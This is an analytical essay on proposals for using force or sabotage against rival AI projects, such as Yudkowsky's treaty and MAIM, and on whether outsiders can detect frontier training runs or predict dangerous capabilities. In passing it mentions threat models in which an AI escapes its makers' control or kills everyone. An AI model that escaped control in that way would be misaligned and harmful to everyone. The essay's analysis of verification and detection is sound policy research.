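In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, called for a treaty whose members would bomb a data centre in a country that refused to join. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that the United States and China restrain each other by threatening sabotage. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urged the US government to rehearse stopping a Chinese project.

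The proposals all start from Begin's worry that once a rival has the capability, it may be too late to act, but they differ in how they would use force. Israel bombed Osirak to deny Iraq a capability, which could work even if Iraq did not expect an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter rivals by threatening force, which works only if the rival knows what is forbidden and believes the threat. Yudkowsky wants governments to agree on a rule first and then use force against violations.

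Begin combined denial with deterrence. The raid denied Iraq its reactor, and the statement of 8 June warned everyone else. But Israel announced its rule the day after enforcing it, so Iraq had never had a published limit to comply with. In 2007 Israel destroyed Syria's reactor and warned only Assad, in private.

### A treaty backed by air strikes

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine, Yudkowsky proposed that governments agree to ban large training runs, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. He also wanted them to track every graphics processor sold, since developers use these chips to train models. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of them, the members should fear a breach of the ban more than a war between nations, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

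Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. He denied this. He meant that the members should destroy the data centre even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons.

Begin wanted to protect Israel from an enemy, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable model would kill everyone, including its makers. He therefore told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests". The ban in his proposed treaty would apply to American companies as much as to Chinese ones. An attacker would need to know which country it was bombing, but would not have to prove that the country or the data centre's owner was hostile.

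The two proposals are most alike in their timing. Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor had started running, and Yudkowsky would bomb a cluster while it was being built. The members would have decided beforehand that any cluster above a certain size was too dangerous, so nobody would have to work out what a particular model could do. But they would also have to bomb clusters meant for harmless work.

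Readers soon argued about whether Osirak was a precedent. One thought Israel had been right to carry out the raid but rejected the comparison because the raid was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. The reader also pointed out that governments had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor, even when many experts expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. This seems right about the law. The raid is a better precedent for a single government attacking an unfinished facility on its own judgement and accepting the condemnation. Yudkowsky's treaty needs many governments to agree in advance to attack facilities in countries that may be far more dangerous than Iraq was.

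### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI when the three published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed combining Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with efforts to keep AI away from terrorists and strengthen the economy and armed forces.

The argument for MAIM, as Wildeford and Oscar Delaney present it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, begins with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination, because whoever has it first can use it to build still better AI and stronger cyber weapons. A careless project might also lose control of its model and destroy everyone. Other great powers would therefore fear for their survival if one state raced ahead. They would stop that state by force, as Delaney restates the next step in *Crucial Considerations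 in ASI Deterrence*, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even strikes on its chips and power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that sabotage is relatively easy. If every government understands this, none should think racing is worthwhile.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a series of increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was doing, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

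Hendrycks later said that thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no humans involved, for example, should trigger an attack. He thought that such an effort would probably take months to produce a superintelligence and that outsiders could notice and disrupt it in that time.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. That retaliation would follow an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, based on its own estimate of how close its rival was to building an AI system that did not yet exist. In this respect, MAIM is closer to the Begin Doctrine than to mutual assured destruction.

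Unlike Begin's doctrine, MAIM is meant to restrain both sides. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor without accepting any limit on its own nuclear programme. Under MAIM, the United States would also have to limit its AI development or expect China to sabotage American projects.

Despite that symmetry, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Blum made a similar case for Israel in 1981, but the UN Security Council voted fifteen to nothing to condemn the Israeli strike. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a government that believes its own project is defensive will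 see sabotage as an attack and may respond to it as one.

### A rehearsal for striking China

Stokes works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and wrote its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed, rather than trying to predict when it would arrive, and asked what the United States and China would then do. One of his recommendations is an exercise in which American officials would play out a Chinese AGI project and decide when and how to intervene against it.

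Stokes considered interventions ranging from diplomacy to bombing. In one scenario, China makes a surprise breakthrough and the United States is behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that the trailing state could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltrating a site or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also wrote that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and considered strikes both before and after China had AGI.

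Stokes described strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Bombing would also cross a threshold that neither country has crossed with the other. Stokes asked for preparation, although headlines about the report made it sound as though he wanted the strikes. Some of his other recommendations point away from war. He wanted diplomatic channels with China for discussing AGI. He also wanted the United States to be ready to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China got it first, which would let the United States catch up without destroying anything.

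Of the three proposals, his is the most like Begin's, because one state would consider force against one named rival. The main difference is that he wants the hard questions answered before a crisis. At an online event in early September, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should work out what intelligence they would need to justify acting. Begin never set such a standard, and acted on the shortest estimate of Iraq's timetable. Agreeing on a standard in advance helps only if leaders keep to it when they are frightened.

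Stokes also gives reasons to doubt that a strike would be worth the risk. In his view, a state that built AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He thinks AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. If he is right on both points, the United States could be planning to bomb a country that is not really racing to build AGI, to stop an advantage that might never appear. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, made a related objection, calling it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how someone might or might not use them later.

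### What leaders would have to believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and one of the three who criticised MAIM, considers when a government would carry out such an attack. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that the decision depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it can do. Leaders are most tempted to attack if they believe that falling behind would threaten their state's survival or its place as a leading power.

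Mueller lists four things that leaders might fear a rival would gain:

- weapons, including cyber weapons, against which nobody else could defend themselves
- defences strong enough to stop a large nuclear attack
- economic growth so fast that it changes the balance of power
- propaganda tools that could reprogram another country's politics

The prospect of perfect defences is probably the most dangerous of these, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has limited time to act. Miles Brundage writes in another chapter of the same volume that such a state may feel an "imperative to strike first".

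James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume, thinks the fear is misplaced. He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile. Nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys, move its weapons or deliver them another way. A country with AGI therefore could not safely invade or bully another nuclear power, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from building AGI first. This contradicts the first premise of MAIM. But if Mueller is right about beliefs, Fearon's argument would prevent an attack only if it persuaded leaders in Washington and Beijing.

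Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty could cause an attack even if nobody has AGI. If neither side can tell for a long time how far the other has got, each may misjudge the other. She concludes, unusually, that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Brundage objects that speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways the race might lead to war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

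This fits the 1981 raid on Osirak. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it is widely believed to have had them for more than a decade by then, so the raid protected a regional monopoly. MAIM mostly relies on the opposite case, in which a state that is behind attacks one that is ahead. The state that is behind has a strong motive, but its opponent may soon be much stronger and able to retaliate. A state that already had AGI could be less afraid of retaliation. The danger between the United States and China may therefore not end when one of them wins the race.

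China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be happy to let American companies go first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would slow the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. The argument for MAIM depends on each side fearing the other's success enough to risk war, and a government following this strategy would not fear it that much.

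### Whether the threat would hold

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence. The essay gives only its author's opinion. For deterrence to work, a rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line. The rival must know where that line is, and the threatening state must be able to see when the rival crosses it. The threatening state also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must care about that comparison.

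The author considers the red line the biggest problem. AI developers automate their own research gradually, so a rival can keep advancing without ever taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. Outsiders also may not be able to see such a step.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections instead of relying on spies. The MIRI author finds this circular. A state would threaten to attack if its rival crossed a line, but it couldn't see the line being crossed until the rival had given in and let inspectors in. It could instead threaten something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. That would be blackmail on a scale with no clear precedent, and governments have good reason to resist blackmail.

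The high stakes also weaken the threat of sabotage. If superintelligence really brings permanent dominance, a government may accept a good deal of sabotage to get it, and a delay of some months would not deter it. The belief that makes a state willing to sabotage its rival therefore also makes the rival willing to continue. To deter the rival, the saboteur would have to threaten damage far beyond the AI project, and that kind of deterrence is more likely to end in a wider war. The MIRI author allows that cautious leaders might still give up if they were fairly sure of losing an enormous investment.

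The essay's only evidence about how such a contest might go comes from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development on both sides. The author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped development, even with physical strikes. This evidence is weak because the results depend on what the designers assumed about sabotage. As the post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* notes, nobody in this debate really knows how hard sabotage would be.

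The MIRI author's solution is to move the red line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or to the gathering of enough chips for frontier training, which are easier to monitor. But a state that enforced such a line would be stopping advanced AI altogether, and would lose its benefits for a time. The proposal is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023, except that it relies on a threat rather than a treaty.

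Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis raised a different doubt, that powerful states might lack the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They added that many American security analysts already know the arguments, and assumed that Chinese analysts do too.

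That is a good reason to expect both countries to have sabotage plans ready, but a weaker reason to expect deterrence, because analysts can know something their leaders do not. In 1980 the American ambassador to Israel warned Washington that an attack on Osirak was likely, and the raid still surprised the next administration. A plan also can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. The MIRI author asks why, in that case, nobody had seen threats or sabotage beyond export restrictions. Sabotage may have stayed secret, governments may not yet have thought AI was dangerous enough, or they may never behave as the theory predicts. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on the proposal, similarly complained that it repeatedly presented what its authors wanted to happen as bound to happen.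 If enough officials come to believe that their rival will inevitably attack, they may prepare in ways that make an attack more likely.

### Making sabotage pointless

RAND researchers have proposed ways to make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely mainly on resilience. Their model is the Cold War, when the superpowers learned to build nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. An AI industry that could absorb an attack and keep working would give a rival less reason to attack it.

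Resilience conflicts with MAIM because a threat of sabotage restrains a state only while its AI projects are easy to damage. A country that protects its data centres also frees itself to race. Supporters of resilience have to hope that leaders will feel less need to strike if they expect their country to survive coming second.

Protection is also expensive and never complete. Mueller notes that an attacker could target chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build and finance them. It could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins, and can look for whichever weak point remains. Some of these attacks cost so little that a state might try them even if they were unlikely to succeed. The defender has to pay for its precautions in advance, and strict security slows its research. Mueller therefore also discusses threats of retaliation and inducements, such as sharing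 technology with a rival that holds back.

### What the two governments have said

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly adopted any of these proposals, and their official steps have been more modest. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping launched a dialogue on AI, and in 2024 both countries announced that humans would keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The nuclear commitment does not protect data centres from sabotage, and neither government has told the other which training runs it would not tolerate.

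Chinese commentators reacted angrily to Stokes. Guancha's *“Utterly Reckless”, US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centres* (2026) accused him of using a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and of pushing competition towards a hot war. A longer version on the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao (2026) acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but said that discussing such strikes in public poisons relations. It added that China wants humans to control military AI and opposes turning technology into a weapon. In Kankan News's *AI Expert on Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centres* (2026), Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute attributed the proposal to American anxiety.

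These are press commentaries, so they are poor evidence of what China's leaders think. They do show how a proposal for an exercise came across in China, where readers heard that Americans were considering strikes but not what China would have to do, or stop doing, to avoid them.

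## Can a frontier training run be detected from outside?

Yudkowsky's treaty, MAIM and the exercise that Stokes recommended all depend on one government detecting what another is training. That government would have to learn that a data centre exists, how many AI chips it holds, and what those chips are working on. Outsiders can find large data centres and estimate their chip counts, but they usually cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

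### Finding the data centre

Among the largest AI data centres, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana about 11, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such sites.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centres. They start from company announcements, news reports, permits and social media posts, then look at satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and spotted a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

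Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the permit documents often list how many there are and how much power each can supply.

Epoch AI's database began with 13 of the largest American sites. By late November 2026 it covered 96, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that it had found 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest may be uncatalogued rather than hidden, because the researchers have concentrated on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and they acknowledge that many sites under 100 megawatts are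 missing. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and spies could presumably find more.

Companies' announcements are a poor substitute for observing their sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and what was happening at the sites.

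Outsiders can also estimate the size of Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing AI chips. But permits are harder to find in many countries than in the United States, so a Chinese analyst can probably learn more about American sites from public documents than an American can about Chinese ones.

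The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, which leaves time for many satellite passes. A government that watches construction can therefore know roughly how much computing power a rival will have next year.

### Estimating the chips

Satellites cannot photograph chips through a roof, so Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and the fans on each one. From these they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and then how much electricity the computers use. To estimate the number of chips from the electricity use, they usually have to infer which chips are inside from who owns the site and when it opened.

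The method can be accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. They think that 80 percent of their estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If they estimated 200 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 140 and 280.

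Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment can also go badly wrong. When the researchers mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips at a site or how much power it uses. Epoch AI's results are fairly good evidence against this claim for power, but weaker evidence against it for chips, because the chip type is often a guess.

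In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that outsiders can use sales records to trace most AI chips to the company that owns them, though not always to a building. They estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists, because those chips probably belong to many small owners.

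People are another source of information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) adds the firms that supply data centres with specialised parts. Israeli intelligence followed Osirak's progress through its contractors' telexes, and a large data centre has many contractors too. Engineers may be the best source on the training run itself, since they know what they are training.

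### How much power a run needs

The size of the site that a run needs depends on how much calculation it involves, how fast the chips work and how long the developer is willing to wait:

number of chips = compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds).

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs about 160,000 chips if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and some cooling, they draw about 225 megawatts, which only a very large site can supply. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same 90 days needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could provide.

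Those assumptions are now somewhat old. xAI's Grok 4 once held the record at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Chips have also improved. If developers train with 8-bit numbers and reach 30 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes for a large site, an H100 sustains about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that servers with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips need about 0.66 kilowatts to match one H100, which needs 1.28. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowances of 14 percent for other computing equipment and 20 percent for cooling and losses raises the 0.66 kilowatts to about 0.9.

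| Size of run, over 90 days | Older assumptions | Current chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 2,200 H100-equivalents, 2 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 22,000 H100-equivalents, 20 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 160,000 chips, 225 MW | 109,000 H100-equivalents, 98 MW |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations | 302,000 chips, 423 MW | 205,000 H100-equivalents, 184 MW |

On current chips, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's therefore needs less power than the much smaller run in the original example. It would still need a big site, but not all of the biggest one. Colossus 2 in Memphis has computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s. It could finish the run in 90 days with under a fifth of its chips, or in about 17 days with all of them.

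A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Over nine months, the record run would need about 68,000 H100-equivalents and 61 megawatts.

A site's size does at least limit what it could be doing. If Horinger's chips were used as efficiently as those in the example, the whole site would need more than seven months to match GPT-6 Astra's compute. Horinger also uses about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same capacity, so a Chinese run on those chips would need a more conspicuous power supply than an American run of the same size.

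The most uncertain input to the calculation is the amount of compute, which developers often don't disclose. Epoch AI's database has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. Some of the published figures are imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

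The best models may also need less compute than the record suggests. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post of 5 December 2026, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, apparently including post-training. A reply points out that "mostly" means the strongest ones could have used more. If 10²⁶ is enough for a frontier model, a developer could train one over 90 days with about 20 megawatts, and an observer who watched only the largest sites could miss it.

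### Why a visible site does not reveal a run

A data centre can switch between running experiments, training a model and serving customers from one day to the next without moving equipment, because all of this work can use the same chips, power lines and cooling. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a site has started operating, but the chips give off heat whether they are training a model or doing other work.

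A very large site does not necessarily contain a frontier run. Most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers, and those developers use much of their own share for experiments and for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how five of them divide their share. These estimates cover each company's total use, so they do not show what a particular building is being used for in a given week. Chip rental contracts are also often secret.

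Electricity use is the most promising outward sign of a training run. In conventional pre-training, all the chips in a run repeatedly stop to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Power use during inference follows customers' requests and is less regular. Parshall cites Kimpson and colleagues, who found that an analyst can tell training from inference by the rhythm of power use at a site's meter. Parshall thinks this could also work further up the grid.

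A foreign government would need frequent power readings from the site's meter or the grid, which the utility would not normally share with it. Even with those readings, it could tell only that training was under way, not who was doing it or what they were training. Post-training would be harder to recognise because much of it is inference, which from outside could look like ordinary customer use. When Prime Intellect post-trained its INTELLECT-2 model on computers in many places, the machines that generated the model's attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those that updated its weights.

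Begin believed he knew when Osirak would start up, but an attacker who wants to strike before a training run finishes would find it harder to set a deadline. Once a data centre is open, its owner can begin a run at any time, and the outside of the building gives no sign of when the run will end.

### Runs spread over several sites

In conventional pre-training, the chips all work on the same version of the model and combine their changes after each batch of text. That takes very fast connections, which is why developers prefer to put the chips in one place. A method called DiLoCo reduces the need for fast connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a while, and then the sites combine their changes.

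Its inventors found that sites could go as many as 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of chips to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that a developer with 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute for the same result.

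*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google used a newer version of the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Existing internet links between data centres can provide roughly that much, so Google did not need to build a special network. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for those trained conventionally. Leading models have far more than 12 billion weights, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work at the frontier.

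*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. The companies are building sites of about a gigawatt each and connecting them. Each site is still visible in satellite images, but the images cannot show that several sites are being used to train the same model, so an observer might find all the buildings and still not know where the run is.

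Volunteer networks would be much harder to see, but as of December 2025 their largest runs had used about a thousand times less compute than the largest conventional ones. The compute used in their runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because the volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips.

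That reason for doubt does not apply to a government or a large company that already owns the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade. The two forecasts are compatible because Epoch AI's covers a shorter period and a different kind of developer.

### Whether anyone would find a secret data centre

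Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a data centre with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s is still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide it. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, which makes them much harder to pick out.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample is too small to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program that uses public images.

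The answer is much less certain if the developer deliberately hides the run. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would need 22,000 H100-equivalents, which is well inside the range. To finish in 90 days, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need about twice the maximum, but it would fit if the developer took nine months. A secret frontier run is therefore possible, but a secret programme that kept pace with the biggest open ones for years seems much less likely, because it would need so many chips.

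Syria's reactor is a warning against relying on images alone, because American satellites reportedly photographed its construction years before anyone recognised it.

Parshall proposes searching the electricity grid instead. A cluster of only 16 H100s, with its cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as about 20 American homes. Utilities already look for loads like this. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites at the peak. The power company compared the electricity entering its lines with the amounts on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

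Some clusters would still not show up in the data, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios for the United States, the number of visits is similar to the number of workplace safety inspections the federal government carries out each year, about 30,000. That is a lot of work, but not unreasonable for a country that wanted to enforce a treaty.

The method suits a government looking for lawbreakers on its own territory. It would be much less useful to the United States in China, or to China in the United States, because the suspected country controls the records and could leave a secret data centre out of the figures it shared.

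### What agreed monitoring could add

An agreement could give outsiders information that satellites can't. Developers would declare large runs in advance, manufacturers would record where each new chip went, and inspectors would visit the data centres. To learn how many chips a declared site had and what they were doing, inspectors could use cameras, measure the power and network traffic, and rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results match.

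Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Chips owned before the agreement are a bigger problem, since someone would have to find any that their owners did not declare. China would also have to open up its own chip industry. Horinger uses Huawei chips, which would not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

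Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring creates opportunities to spy, and that better technology does not remove this problem. Daley's example is the 1963 negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy. The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

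Daley thinks that AI would worsen the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting secrets. If the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, each would have to open records and buildings to prove that it had declared them all. That access might also reveal how it trains its models or where it is vulnerable. If it limited access to protect those secrets, some doubt would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the records would help inspectors catch violations, but would also help them infer things that nobody agreed to disclose.

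Cryptography may ease the problem. Daley describes chips that could prove how they were used without disclosing details of the training. This would protect a company's methods more than its buildings, because inspectors would still have to know where the chips are, and a list of locations would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb them. Iran made a similar argument to the IAEA in 2026.

Daley's agreement would require the two countries only to warn each other, so both could continue to develop AI. Even so, Daley expects it to appeal to both only if neither thinks a small lead would last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to tell its rival what it was doing. MAIM assumes that countries would expect this, so monitoring would be hardest to agree on when its supporters most want it.

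### How Osirak was easier to watch

Iraq had only one important reactor, and French technicians worked there every day. An American or Chinese developer can build at home with its own staff, so its rival may have no foreigners on site to learn from. The nearest substitutes are foreign chip suppliers, who know what they sold but may not know what the buyer is using the chips for.

Nuclear material also leaves evidence that computation does not. Inspectors at Osirak could count the fuel, and any attempt to make plutonium would have used it up abnormally fast. A training run does not use up chips, so an inspector who counted the chips in a data centre afterwards would need records made during the run to know that it had taken place.

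## Can an observer tell how close a training run is to a dangerous capability?

An intelligence agency that had located a frontier training run would still have to work out when the model would become dangerous. For Osirak, Begin had a physical deadline, the reactor's start-up. A training run has milestones too, such as the end of pre-training, but none of them marks the point when a model becomes dangerous. The model may pick up a worrying skill halfway through pre-training, or only months later in post-training, and its developers often find out by testing it.

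### What developers can predict

Developers follow a run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next fragment).

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of 37 percent would have a loss of 0.99, and one that always gave it 47 percent would have a loss of about 0.76. Perplexity, which also comes up in this debate, is the same measurement on another scale.

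Before a large run, developers train much smaller models and fit a curve to the results, roughly of the form

loss ≈ floor + A ÷ compute^α,

where A and α are constants and the floor is the part of the text that no model could predict. The curve tells them what loss to expect from the large run, and if the run departs from it they know that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

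A forecast of a model's general strength does not give the date on which it will be able to break into a bank or design a pathogen. The MIRI essay on MAIM notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

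### OpenAI's record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published those figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to argue that developers should use loss as a common measure for safety limits. Huxiu's *Humanity Is Running Out of Time* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, lists the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects another jump between 0.68 and 0.70.

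When OpenAI will reach that range depends on which trend continues, so the range is not a substitute for a reactor's start-up date. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November, according to Machine Heart's *Anthropic Makes Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curve* (2026). At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter the range in about two and a half months and leave it in four, while at the older rate it would enter in 17 months and leave in 28. The plutonium estimates for Osirak were further apart than this, but the people making them did not have Iraq's own measurements.

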